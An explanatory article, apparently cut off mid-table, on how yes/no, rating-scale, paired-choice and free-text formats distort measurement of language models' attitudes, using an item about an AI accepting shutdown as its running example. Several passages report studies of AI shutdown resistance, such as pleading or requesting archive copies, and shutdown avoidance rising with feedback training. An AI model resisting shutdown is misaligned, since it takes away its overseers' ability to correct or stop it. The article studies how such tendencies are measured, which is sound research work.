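# Yes/No Answers, Rating Scales and Free Text: How Answer Format Affects the Measurement of Attitudes in Language Models

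## What are the answer formats, and what does it mean to measure a model's attitude?

A language model is a program that generates text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. Researchers often want to know what a model tends to favour or oppose, for example whether its answers lean left or right, or whether it objects to being replaced. They have mostly borrowed the method of opinion polls. They put statements to the model and treat its answers as evidence of what it tends to favour or oppose.

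An *item* is one question or statement together with its permitted answers, so a sentence with yes/no answers and the same sentence with a five-step scale are two different items. The model's *stance* on an item, written θ, is how far it favours or opposes what the item says. We can't observe θ directly, so we estimate it from the model's answers. *Attitude* here means a measurable tendency to favour or oppose a statement, with no claim about inner states. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared nine models with American survey respondents. They wrote of "LM opinions" throughout, but explained in a footnote that they do not take the models to have opinions of their own.

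### One statement in five formats

Take the statement "An AI system should accept being shut down when its operators ask."

A *binary format* permits two answers, such as yes/no or agree/disagree. The answer shows the direction of the model's stance but not its strength. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), a paper on changing a small model's shutdown answers by altering its internal activity, uses the words KEEP and STOP as the two answers, and cautions that a preference for KEEP does not demonstrate a motive of self-preservation. The two answers can also be whole replies. In the instructions for writing test items in *Less is Enough* (2026), a user announces a shutdown, a deletion or a rewrite of the model's code and asks for the model's reaction. One option, (A) or (B), objects, and the other accepts neutrally. Neither option fits a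 model that would accept but ask for the reason first.

A *Likert scale* is an ordered set of labelled answers, usually four to seven, from strong disagreement to strong agreement. "Agree" and "strongly agree" now count as different answers to the shutdown statement, so the scale records some of the attitude's strength, but not the reasons for it. On a five-point scale, an evasive answer and a considered neutral one are both recorded as 3. *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a template with six labels and no midpoint, which forces the model to lean towards agreement or disagreement even if it has no leaning.

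A *scalar rating* is a number on a stated range, such as 0 to 10 or 0 to 100. The term also covers Likert answers that a researcher has coded as numbers. A model might rate its agreement with the shutdown statement at 85. That is more specific than "agree", but usually only the ends of the range are labelled, and researchers have to repeat the question to find out whether an 85 differs consistently from an 80.

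*Paired forced choice* needs a second statement, for instance "An AI system should finish its current task before it shuts down." The model must pick the statement it prefers, or the one that fits it better. The answer shows which statement ranks higher but not how much the model agrees with either, so a model could favour both statements, or oppose both, and still pick the same one. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) has a minimal version of the prompt, which consists of two descriptions of the world, the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and an instruction to reply with only "A" or "B".

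With more than two statements, researchers can present them in pairs and count how often the model picks each one. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) does this for every pair, labelling the two statements with random letters. It asks in both orders and under several prompt wordings, and repeats each query. Twenty statements make 190 pairs, so two orders, three wordings and five repeats require 5,700 queries. For moral dilemmas with two possible actions, *Mind the Gap* (2026) also allows the answers "Equal" and "Depends", which a strictly forced choice would have turned into preferences. It leaves these answers out of the ranking and reports their share separately.

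An *open-ended response* is an answer in the model's own words. Asked what it thinks of the shutdown statement, a model might write that an AI system should comply, except where a patient's ventilator depends on the system. None of the closed formats above can record that exception. To count open-ended responses, though, a person or a *judge model* (a second language model used for this task) has to assign each one a category or score, which discards such details.

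The rule for that reduction can determine the result. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes judge instructions that sort replies into resistance to shutdown and graceful acceptance. Resistance includes pleading, stalling and any request for a backup or an archive copy, so a model that says a warm goodbye and asks for an archive copy is classed as resisting. The instructions also concern the model's *own* shutdown, while the running example concerns AI systems in general. A model could endorse the general rule but object in its own case, so an answer about one is at best indirect evidence about the other.

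### Getting an answer out of a model

A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is; at temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token. A researcher can either read the text the model writes or, without generating any text, read the probabilities of the answer tokens.

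Santurkar and colleagues read probabilities. They ended the prompt where the answer letter should come, took the log probability ℓ of each letter, and rescaled so that the shares sum to one:

p(k) = exp(ℓ_k) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j)

Suppose the shutdown statement on a five-point scale gives shares of 0.02, 0.08, 0.10, 0.50 and 0.30 for the answers 1 to 5. The average rating is 0.02 × 1 + 0.08 × 2 + 0.10 × 3 + 0.50 × 4 + 0.30 × 5 = 3.98. The method is attractive because one query gives a whole distribution. However, because the shares are rescaled to sum to 1, they could be the same even if the five digits together held only 3% of the probability because the model was about to open with "As an AI".

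This way of reading answers made sense for earlier models. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that models such as GPT-3 followed instructions so poorly that their written answers were hard to interpret, and ranking the options by probability was the practical alternative. Developers have since trained chat models to follow instructions, and those models may start a reply with "Sure" or decline to answer. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) put 414 opinion questions to six chat models and compared the most probable first token with the answer in the written reply. The two differed in 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. These models date from 2023, and I would not apply the percentages to current ones, since the mismatch shrank as the models grew. But the two readings can still differ, so evaluators have to state which one they used.

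Many commercial models do not expose their probabilities, so researchers have to estimate them by sampling. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, read the probabilities of the tokens "1" to "5" where they could. For the other models, they drew ten answers at temperature 1 and used the frequencies. Ten draws give a coarse estimate, because an answer with a true probability of 3% will be missing from all ten about three times in four.

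Written answers then need *extraction*, the step that turns a reply into one of the permitted options. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-assessment, Exhibition, and Recognition*, a review of personality tests on language models, list text-matching rules and purpose-built parsers among the usual tools. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, simple string matching recovered the right option in only 55% of replies, compared with 99% for a classifier they trained on hand-labelled examples. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) leaves little to extract by asking for a letter only and cutting replies off at 16 tokens.

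Researchers need a separate rule for counting refusals. A model may pick an option labelled "Refused", or it may ignore the options and decline in prose. Wang and colleagues counted both as refusals. Santurkar and colleagues left the refusal option out of the opinion distribution and reported its probability separately. Including refusals in the denominator can change the result a good deal. If a model declines the shutdown item in 60 of 100 samples, agrees in 30 and disagrees in 10, it agrees in 75% of its answers but 30% of its samples. Wen and colleagues describe several ways researchers try to prevent refusals, such as demanding a bare number, rewording the item in the third person or giving the model a role. Rewording the item or assigning a role may well get an answer, but the model is then responding to a somewhat different item.

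### Putting ratings on one range

To compare ratings from different ranges, researchers subtract the lowest possible rating and divide by the width of the range:

y = (x − min) / (max − min)

For a statement worded in the opposite direction, the converted score is 1 − y. Applied to the shutdown item:

| Answer | Coding | Value from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | no = 0, yes = 1 | 1.00 |
| "Agree" on five points | 4 on 1–5 | 0.75 |
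| "Agree" on six points | 5 on 1–6 | 0.80 |
| 8 out of 10 | 8 on 0–10 | 0.80 |
| Yes in 15 of 20 samples | average of 0s and 1s | 0.75 |

Dividing by the maximum alone is a mistake on scales that start at 1, because it turns full disagreement on a five-point scale into 0.2. The correct formula aligns only the ends of the scales. "Agree" still becomes 0.75 or 0.80 depending on the number of labels, and the formula assumes equal steps between labels, which nobody has shown for the model in question. The last row is also somewhat suspect, because a model that wavers between yes and no gets the same 0.75 as one that steadily answers "agree". Win shares from paired choices do not belong in the table, since they depend on which other statements were included in the comparison.

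### Error, reliability and validity

A simple way to think about any of these numbers is

answer = θ + systematic error + random error

*Random error* varies from one answer to the next, as when a model rates the shutdown statement 4, 4, 5, 3 and 4 in five samples. Averaging n independent samples shrinks this error in proportion to 1/√n. *Systematic error* shifts answers in the same direction every time. If a model tends to choose whichever option comes last, and "strongly agree" always comes last, averaging more samples makes the estimate of its agreement more precise but still too high.

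*Reliability* is the degree to which repeated or equivalent measurements give the same result. At temperature zero, the same prompt tends to return the same answer, which makes reliability look perfect, so a useful test has to vary the prompt. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) created 2,500 versions of a personality questionnaire by combining five instructions, five wordings of the items, ten languages, five styles of option label and two option orders. GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.4 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 in human data. The model's scores therefore varied less across prompts than scores vary between people, which is encouraging but a weaker test than comparing a person's answers with their own earlier ones.

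*Validity* is the degree to which a measurement reflects what it is said to measure. A model could rate the shutdown statement 5 every time and still plead for its survival when a user says it will be deleted. The rating would then be a reliable but invalid measure of how the model reacts to its own shutdown.

*Acquiescence* is a tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Suppose a model rates the shutdown statement at 0.70 and its opposite, "An AI system should resist being shut down when its operators ask", at 0.60. Consistent answers would sum to 1, but these sum to 1.30. If acquiescence adds the same amount to both, it adds 0.15 to each, and the model's stance on the shutdown statement is 0.55, much closer to the midpoint than 0.70.

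A *response style* is a habit of using a scale in a particular way regardless of an item's content. For example, two models may favour shutdown equally strongly, but one answers 5 and the other answers 4 because it avoids the ends of scales. Comparing the models' attitudes requires *measurement invariance*, which means that respondents with the same stance give the same answers apart from chance.

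Researchers also need to specify which *persona* they are measuring, meaning the character the model answers as. This can be its default assistant or a character assigned by a prompt or by training. Samway and colleagues ran their items without a persona prompt, then with prompts that made the model a "staunch defender" of individual rights or of government authority. A shutdown rating given under either prompt would have to be attributed to that persona, which may also use the scale differently from the default assistant.

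### Where the formats came from

Most of these answer formats are older than computing. In the late 1920s the psychologist Louis Thurstone developed a method for turning paired comparisons into a scale, and another for measuring attitudes with statements whose favourability he had fixed in advance. Rensis Likert introduced a simpler scale in 1932. Respondents graded each statement from strong approval to strong disapproval, and the researcher added up the grades. Likert used "scale" to mean the whole set of statements, though many people now use it to mean the answer options under each one.

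Perez and colleagues (2022) published an influential early collection of binary items for language models in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) still uses 36 of its two-choice datasets about assistant behaviour and personality. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, Perez and colleagues found that shutdown avoidance increased with more reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the outputs people prefer. In March 2023 Santurkar and colleagues released OpinionQA, which turned 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's American polls into prompts.

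Evaluations from 2026 tend to combine formats. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) tested 17 models for authoritarian leanings with statements from 15 survey instruments. The models answered once on a Likert scale, where they could generate only the valid options, and once in free text, which three judge models then rated for agreement. The benchmark also includes 120 short scenarios, each with five courses of action matching the five levels of agreement, and 1,000 realistic writing requests on political topics. Samway and colleagues likewise collected five-point ratings and free text on the same scenarios. Their labels include "conditionally reject" and "conditionally endorse", so the ventilator answer would fit one of them.

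*Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of political bias, collects both five-point answers, because they can be compared directly across conditions, and open text, because it is closer to how people ordinarily use an assistant. Another reason to collect both is that the two formats can give different results for the same model. The earlier studies that *GYROval* (2026) reviews conflict even on which way forced choice shifts the results.

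## How much information does a yes/no answer lose compared with a rating?

Suppose two models have stances of 0.55 and 0.95 on the shutdown statement, on a scale from 0 to 1. If asked for a yes or no, both may say yes, and the difference between them is lost. In the *threshold model*, a simple account of this loss, a respondent says yes whenever its stance θ is above a cut-off c, no matter how far above.

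The cut-off between no and yes need not be at the midpoint of the rating scale. *The National Composite Index for Family Planning (NCIFP)* reports both yes/no and rating scores for the same 20 items about family-planning efforts. Respondents who answered yes to an item then rated the effort from 1 (non-existent) to 10 (extremely strong). The total score was 71.0 from the yes/no answers but 48.2 from the ratings, probably because many respondents said yes to efforts they rated as weak or middling.

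A yes/no answer can carry at most 1 bit of information, a five-point rating 2.3 bits and a whole number from 0 to 100 about 6.7 bits. Answers carry this much only if respondents use all the permitted options equally often. If 95% of the answers to an item are yes, each one carries 0.29 bits on average. In *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026), six models rated their confidence in their own answers from 0 to 100, and the ratings carried only 0.95 to 1.88 bits. Those ratings measured confidence rather than attitude, but they suggest that a 101-point scale may convey much less than 6.7 bits.

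### Splitting a score in two

The loss has an exact value in one simple case. Say researchers have a shutdown rating for each of many models, and the ratings follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The researchers code every model above the median as +1 and every model below it as −1. Let z be a model's original rating, measured in standard deviations from the average. The correlation between the split score and the original is then the average size of z, ignoring its sign:

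E|z| = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80

Splitting the ratings at their median weakens their linear relationship with any other measure by the same factor. If the ratings correlated at 0.50 with how often the models obeyed a stop command in a test, the split ratings would correlate at 0.40. If the researchers also split the test results at their median, the correlation would fall to 0.33, assuming both measures were normally distributed before the splits.

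If scores are normally distributed, a median split loses the least information. If the cut-off instead leaves 90% of the models on the yes side, the factor drops from 0.80 to 0.58, and the correlation of 0.50 becomes 0.29. This loss affects statements that nearly every model endorses, because a yes/no item separates the few dissenters from the other models but can't distinguish among the others. If the models form two tight groups on either side of the cut-off, a yes/no answer captures nearly all the information about their stances.

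### Where the midpoint goes

Researchers who collapse a five-point scale into two categories must also decide how to code the middle answer. In *AI-Augmented Surveys*, Kim and Lee (2023) recoded the answers to 3,699 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, as 1 or 0 so they could predict which side each person was on. A language model proposed the codes, and the researchers checked and corrected them. Their rule codes every neutral answer as 0.

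| Original answers | Recoded as |
|---|---|
| Strongly agree, agree, neither, disagree, strongly disagree | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| The same answers, where disagreement counts as the positive side | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Too little, about right, too much | 1, 0, 0 |
| Spend much more, more, the same, less, much less | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |

Under this coding, someone who wants spending to stay the same is in the same group as someone who wants deep cuts. The result also depends on which side the neutral answers are grouped with. Suppose a model answers the shutdown item 100 times, with 40 answers on the agree side, 30 in the middle and 30 on the disagree side. With the coding in the first row of the table, the group that contains agreement has 40 answers. With the coding in the second row, it has 70, because it also includes the neutral answers. If the researchers drop the neutral answers, agreement is 57%.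 If they assign them to yes or no at random, as Rivera-Garrido, Ramos-Sosa and colleagues (2022) did in *Continuous and binary sets of responses differ in the field*, it is about 55%.

Similar labels can also fall on opposite sides of the binary split. Kim and Lee code "fairly important" on a five-point scale as 1 and "somewhat important" on a four-point scale as 0.

Kim and Lee found no systematic difference in difficulty between predicting answers on scales with an odd number of options and on scales with an even number. That is reassuring for their purpose, but it doesn't show that neutral respondents disagree, since a prediction method could learn the rule "agrees or doesn't" just as easily as "agrees or disagrees". For a study of a model's attitudes, it seems safer to report the neutral share separately.

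Collapsing the scale to yes/no also hides changes in how strongly a model agrees or disagrees. If retraining moves a model's typical answer from "agree" to "strongly agree", its converted rating rises from 0.75 to 1.00, but its recoded answer stays at 1.

### How many answers a comparison needs

Because each yes/no answer carries less information, researchers need more of them to tell two models apart. A common target is 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. For two yes rates p₁ and p₂, the number of independent answers needed from each model is roughly

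n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For ratings with standard deviation d and a difference g between the two averages, it is

n = 7.85 × 2d² / g²

Detecting a gap between 50% and 60% yes takes about 385 answers per model, while detecting a gap of 0.10 in ratings with a standard deviation of 0.15 takes about 35. Ten percentage points of yes answers and 0.10 on a rating scale are different quantities, and most of the elevenfold difference in sample size arises because the first gap is small and the second is large.

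The threshold model allows a direct comparison of yes/no answers and ratings. Suppose two language models each have stances on a large pool of statements that are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.15. Suppose also that the ratings report those stances accurately, and that both models answer yes when their stance is above 0.5.

| Average stances of the two models | Yes rates | Yes/no answers per model | Ratings per model |
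|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 and 0.538 | 50% and 60% | 385 | 245 |
| 0.50 and 0.60 | 50% and 75% | 56 | 35 |
| 0.70 and 0.80 | 91% and 98% | 176 | 35 |

Near the cut-off, the yes/no format needs about 1.6 times as many answers as the rating scale, the same loss as in the median split (1/0.80² ≈ 1.6). In the last row it needs five times as many, because both models answer yes to nearly everything. An evaluator restricted to yes/no answers therefore does better with statements on which the models are likely to be divided.

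These counts assume *independent* answers, and it is tempting to get them by asking the same few questions over and over. Suppose a researcher wants a model's average stance on human control of AI, and puts m items to it k times each. If b is the standard deviation of the model's stances across items, and w is the standard deviation of its repeated answers to one item, the standard error of the average is

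√(b²/m + w²/(mk))

Repeating items shrinks only the second term. With b = 0.15 and w = 0.05, ten items asked once each give a standard error of 0.050. Asking each item 40 times lowers it to 0.0475, while asking 400 different items once each lowers it to 0.008. A researcher who treated the 400 repeated answers as independent would also report 0.008, about a sixth of the true figure. New items help because the model may favour shutdown on request but oppose letting operators rewrite its goals. Adding 400 paraphrases of the shutdown statement would help little, since they all mean nearly the same thing.

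### What a yes rate measures

Repetition does help with a different question, namely how far a model favours one particular item. The strict threshold model predicts the same answer every time, but sampled answers often vary. A more realistic version makes the switch from no to yes gradual. If θ is now the distance of the stance from the cut-off, the probability of a yes is

p = σ(θ/s), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

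The quantity s describes how gradually the answer changes with the stance. When s is close to zero, the model switches abruptly from no to yes at the cut-off. When s is large, even a model with a clear leaning gives mixed answers.

The two models from the start of this section have stances of 0.55 and 0.95, and the cut-off is 0.5. If s = 0.1 for both, the first answers yes 62% of the time and the second 99%. If each were asked once, they would probably give the same answer, even though their yes rates differ by 37 percentage points.

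A yes rate determines only the ratio θ/s, and s may differ between models, so the rate mixes a model's stance (θ) with its decisiveness. With θ = 0.2, a model with s = 0.1 says yes 88% of the time and a model with s = 0.5 says yes 60% of the time, although their stances are equal. A model with a weaker stance, θ = 0.04, also says yes 60% of the time if s = 0.1. More samples make the estimate of the ratio more precise but don't separate stance from decisiveness.

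The sampling temperature also changes s. When the software chooses between a "yes" token and a "no" token, the log-odds of a yes equal the log probability of "yes" minus that of "no", divided by the temperature. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises a yes rate of 88% to 98% without changing the model. Two evaluations of the same model at different temperatures could therefore correctly report different yes rates.

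To separate θ from s, researchers need another measure that varies with the stance, such as ratings of the same items. In *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025) had five models answer 210 value statements with yes or no and also rate them from 0 to 10. They fitted a logistic curve predicting the yes rate from the ratings, with a separate slope for each model. The slope is analogous to 1/s, because a steep curve means that a small change in rating goes with a large change in the yes rate. The comparison is loose because the models ran at temperature zero and answered as simulated survey respondents, so the yes rates varied with the assigned profile rather than with repeated sampling. Interpreting the slopes this way also assumes that the ratings track the stance well.

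### How many categories human respondents need

Survey researchers have compared answer formats in people for a century and still disagree about how much the number of categories matters. Preston and Colman (2000) ran one of the more thorough experiments, reported in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*. They asked 149 people, most of them undergraduates, to rate five aspects of a shop or restaurant they had recently visited. Each person rated every aspect on eleven scales, ten with 2 to 11 points and one with 101 points, and 129 of them repeated the ratings one to three weeks later.

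| Points on the scale | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between first and second round | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Correlation with an overall rating of the place | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

Two-point answers were significantly less repeatable than answers on scales with six to ten points, and answers on the 101-point scale were less repeatable than those on the eight- and nine-point scales. The differences in the second row were not statistically significant. The overall rating was also a weak check on validity because it came from the same people in the same questionnaire.

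The two-point scale did notably well. A single split would cut a correlation by about a fifth, but here the correlation with the overall rating fell only from 0.89 to 0.83. Part of the reason may be that Preston and Colman added up the five answers before computing the correlation. Five two-point answers give a total with six possible values, which restores some of the gradation. Respondents disliked the short scales. Asked how well each scale let them express their feelings, they gave the two-point scale 18 out of 100 and the 101-point scale 79.

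Other work also favours more than two categories, up to a point. Alwin and Krosnick argued in 1991 that adding categories increases reliability. Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz recommended four to seven categories in *Effect of the Number of Response Categories on the Reliability and Validity of Rating Scales* (2008). They found little gain from seven onwards and warned against offering more categories than respondents can tell apart. For agree/disagree items, Revilla, Saris and Krosnick concluded in 2014 that five categories give better data than seven or eleven.

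The type of answer option also matters. In 2010, Saris and colleagues compared agree/disagree options with options written for the specific question. Rivera-Garrido and colleagues cite that work as recommending question-specific options when the answers can refer directly to the issue. The shutdown item could then ask how acceptable it is for an AI system to refuse a shutdown, with answers from "never acceptable" to "always acceptable".

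Marketing researchers have made the strongest case for binary items. In *Quick, simple and reliable*, Dolnicar, Grün and Leisch (2011) had people answer the same questions more than once. The binary answers were as reliable as the multi-category ones and quicker to give, and a manager would have drawn much the same conclusions from either. In *One legacy of Mazanec*, Dolnicar and Leisch (2012) reported that binary answers were more stable than answers on a seven-point scale and had higher concurrent validity, meaning that they agreed better with another measure taken at about the same time. In *"Pick-any" measures contaminate brand image studies*, Dolnicar, Rossiter and Grün (2012) found that 70% of the associations between a brand and an attribute were stable with forced binary answers, compared with 59% on a seven-point scale.

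Percentages of that kind call for some caution. If "stable" means giving the same answer twice, two-option items have an advantage, because random answers would match half the time with two equally likely options but only one time in seven with seven. A highly repeatable item can also lose a lot of information. The models with stances of 0.55 and 0.95 could both say yes every time, which would make the item perfectly repeatable but useless for telling them apart. The yes/no format seems most defensible when researchers want the direction of an attitude, averaged over many items. Its speed matters less for language models than for people, because models don't get tired or lose interest.

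Changing the answer format can shift the average answer as well as reduce precision. Rivera-Garrido and colleagues randomly assigned 360 households in Honduras to answer 30 questions about menstruation and reproductive health, either with yes or no or on a slider from 0 to 10. They counted slider positions above 5 as yes. People in the yes/no group gave 2.3 more yes answers out of 30, an increase of about 13%. (The article also describes this as a probability "2.3 times higher", which is a mistake.) The difference was significant for ten of the 30 questions, and the yes/no group agreed more on all ten.

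Under the threshold model, these respondents seem to have had a cut-off for yes somewhat below the middle of the slider. However, the ends of the slider meant complete certainty that something would or would not happen, so the two groups may have understood the questions differently. The researchers also had no true answers to check either format against.

The Honduran result may not hold for language models. Lu and colleagues converted their models' ratings in almost the same way and found a difference in the opposite direction. The converted ratings counted as support for the value statements 74.5% of the time, but the same models supported the statements only 60.7% of the time when they had to answer yes or no.

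## What distorts a model's yes/no and agree/disagree answers?

The models Lu and colleagues tested supported value statements less often in yes/no answers than their ratings implied. Either a high cut-off for "yes" or a habit of answering "no" whatever the question would produce that gap. In people, the best-known habit is the opposite, a tendency to agree whatever the question, called acquiescence. It appears in both political polls and personality tests, and the survey researcher Jon Krosnick estimated its size at about 10% in 1999. One explanation is that respondents don't like to contradict whoever wrote the questionnaire.

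Language models learn from text that people wrote and reproduce several human biases, such as sensitivity to the order of items, so it seemed reasonable to expect acquiescence from them too. Braun (2025) tested for it in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*.

### The search for acquiescence

Tjuatja and colleagues ran the first direct test in 2024, on models of the Llama 2 and GPT-3 generation. They took 176 questions with two options, such as whether someone mostly shares or mostly receives news on social media, and turned them into yes/no questions with phrases such as "wouldn't you say". The rewording changed the answers, but in no consistent direction. Braun objected that it isn't always clear whether a "yes" to such a question expresses agreement.

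His own test used nine classification tasks on legal texts, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. In a typical task the model has to decide whether a contract clause is valid or void. Each of five models saw every text under five wordings:

- a neutral question that names both options
- "Is this clause valid?"
- "Do you agree that this clause is valid?"
- "Don't you agree that this clause is valid?"
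- "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

That made 38,010 prompts per model. In English, all five models answered "no" to the plain yes/no question between 31% and 203% more often than they had picked the second option ("void" in this example) under the neutral wording. "Do you agree" had a similar effect. Under "Do you disagree", a "no" means that the clause is valid, yet four of the five models still answered "no" more often than they had answered "void" under the neutral wording. Braun concluded that the models lean towards the word "no", even where it expresses agreement, rather than towards agreeing or disagreeing.

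That last step depends on a doubtful baseline. Under "Do you disagree", "no" stands for the *first* option, so a consistent model should answer "no" as often as it chose "valid", not as often as it chose "void". The first four rows below all count verdicts equivalent to "valid" across 3,394 English texts.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 24B | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
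| First option, neutral wording | 2,915 | 2,704 | 2,985 | 1,768 | 2,129 |
| "Yes" to the plain question | 2,003 | 1,306 | 2,398 | 1,263 | 1,249 |
| "Yes" to "Do you agree" | 2,279 | 1,416 | 2,557 | 1,289 | 1,417 |
| "No" to "Do you disagree" | 1,390 | 734 | 1,605 | 269 | 1,476 |
| Share of "no" over "agree" and "disagree" together | 37% | 40% | 36% | 35% | 51% |

The last row, calculated from Braun's counts, is the more direct check for a leaning towards "yes" or "no". "Agree" and "disagree" are opposites, so a model that treats them that way and favours neither answer would answer "no" to exactly half of the "agree" and "disagree" questions combined, whatever its view of the clauses. GPT-4o comes close to that. The other four models answered "yes" more often than "no".

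The drop from the first row to the second, which appears in all five models, still needs explaining. A bias towards "no" would produce it, but so would a preference for the last answer listed, because every yes/no prompt named "Yes" before "No". The neutral wording may also have been biased.

Braun lists further limits. All the texts come from the legal domain, he tried only one prompt per wording, and the German and Polish results show no clear pattern. In German, the plain yes/no question raised the "no" count by 220% for Mistral but lowered it by 24% for GPT-4o. The tasks have correct answers, so they test how a model classifies a text rather than what it favours. All five models are well behind current ones.

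### Two questions that should get opposite answers

Cheung, Maier and Lieder studied this problem in moral questions in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025). They asked models about the same dilemma in two opposed ways, for instance whether they approve of a course of action and, separately, whether they oppose it. According to *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026), the models too often said yes to both or no to both. This inconsistency was far larger than the effect of such rewording on people, and it persisted over repeated runs. In an earlier study, *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable* (2023), Shu, Zhang and colleagues reversed the meaning of questionnaire statements, and most of the 17 models they tested often failed to reverse their answers.

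A pair of opposed questions allows a simple calculation. Let p₊ be the probability that the model favours the course of action when "yes" is the favourable answer, and p₋ the same probability when "no" is the favourable answer. Then

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1  and  b = p₊ − p₋

Here z estimates the stance, on a range from −1 to +1, and b measures the bias from the answer format. Suppose a model is asked about an AI system that accepts shutdown on request. It answers yes to "Do you approve?" in 30% of samples and yes to "Do you oppose?" in 10%. The favourable answers are yes to the first question and no to the second, so p₊ = 0.30 and p₋ = 1 − 0.10 = 0.90. That gives z = 0.20, a slightly favourable stance on accepting shutdown, and b = −0.60, a strong bias towards "no". An evaluator would have reported 30% support after asking only the first question and 90% after asking only the second.

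The bias b also equals the sum of the two yes rates minus one (0.30 + 0.10 − 1 = −0.60). The difference between the yes rates, here 0.20, is the stance, though it is easy to mistake it for the bias.

Some researchers try to remove the bias from the probabilities instead. Bhatt and Ivanova (2025) correct a preference between "yes" and "no" at the level of tokens, in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*. An older method by Zhao and colleagues (2021) estimates the preference from prompts without content and subtracts it. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.27 where nothing favours either answer, the log-odds of "yes" are too low by about 1. Adding 1 to the log-odds in the example above raises the yes rates from 30% and 10% to 54% and 23%, which shrinks b from −0.60 to −0.23. The method needs access to the model's probabilities. It also assumes that the whole bias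 is a preference for a word, and that this preference is equally strong in a prompt without content and in a real question.

### Word, position and verdict

When a model answers "no" to "Do you approve? Answer yes or no", it expresses disapproval, uses the word "no" and picks the second of two options. The model might favor disapproval, the word or the position, and the pair of questions yields a single b that doesn't show which. Huang designed an experiment to separate the three effects.

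He used 20 established moral dilemmas about matters such as sacrificing one person for others, redistribution and assisted dying. In each, one course of action breaks a moral rule or does harm for the greater good, and the other keeps to the rule. Positive scores favour the first. He tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families in 23 configurations, which differ mainly in how much reasoning he requested, and made 1,353,104 separate calls, all at temperature 1. Some models refused to answer two dilemmas about a vet, so the main results use the other 18. The dilemmas may well have been in the models' training data, but this matters less here than it would in a test of moral competence, because every comparison is between versions of the same question.

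The first step is to print the options in both orders. Suppose b is −0.60 when the prompt ends "yes or no" and −0.20 when it ends "no or yes". The average, −0.40, is the effect of the word, regardless of order. Half the difference, −0.20, is the effect of position, and its negative sign means the model favours the last option. The two effects add up to −0.60 with "yes or no" and partly cancel with "no or yes", leaving −0.20.

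The word term still mixes the word with the verdict, because "yes" is always the affirmative answer. Huang therefore replaced the words with neutral labels. The prompt asks whether the model approves and tells it to reply with A for yes or B for no. He then varied the verb, the meaning of the letters and the printed order independently, which gives eight versions. Averaged over the printed order, a model's rates of affirmative answers might look like this:

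| | A means yes | B means yes |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you approve?" | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| "Do you oppose?" | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The stance is the difference between the rows, 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. The bias towards the letter A is the average difference between the columns, 0.10. Because the two verbs reverse each other, a consistent model would give affirmative answers half the time. This model gives them 70% of the time overall, which is 2 × 0.70 − 1 = 0.40 on a scale from −1 to +1. Huang calls this preference for the affirmative verdict, whichever question the model gets, *verdict attachment*.

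### What separating them revealed

The table shows six of the 23 configurations. "Apparent bias" is b when "yes" is printed first, and equals the sum of the next two columns.

| Configuration | Apparent bias | Word | Position | Verdict attachment (A/B labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
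| Claude Opus 5, no reasoning | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum reasoning | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no reasoning | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no reasoning | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

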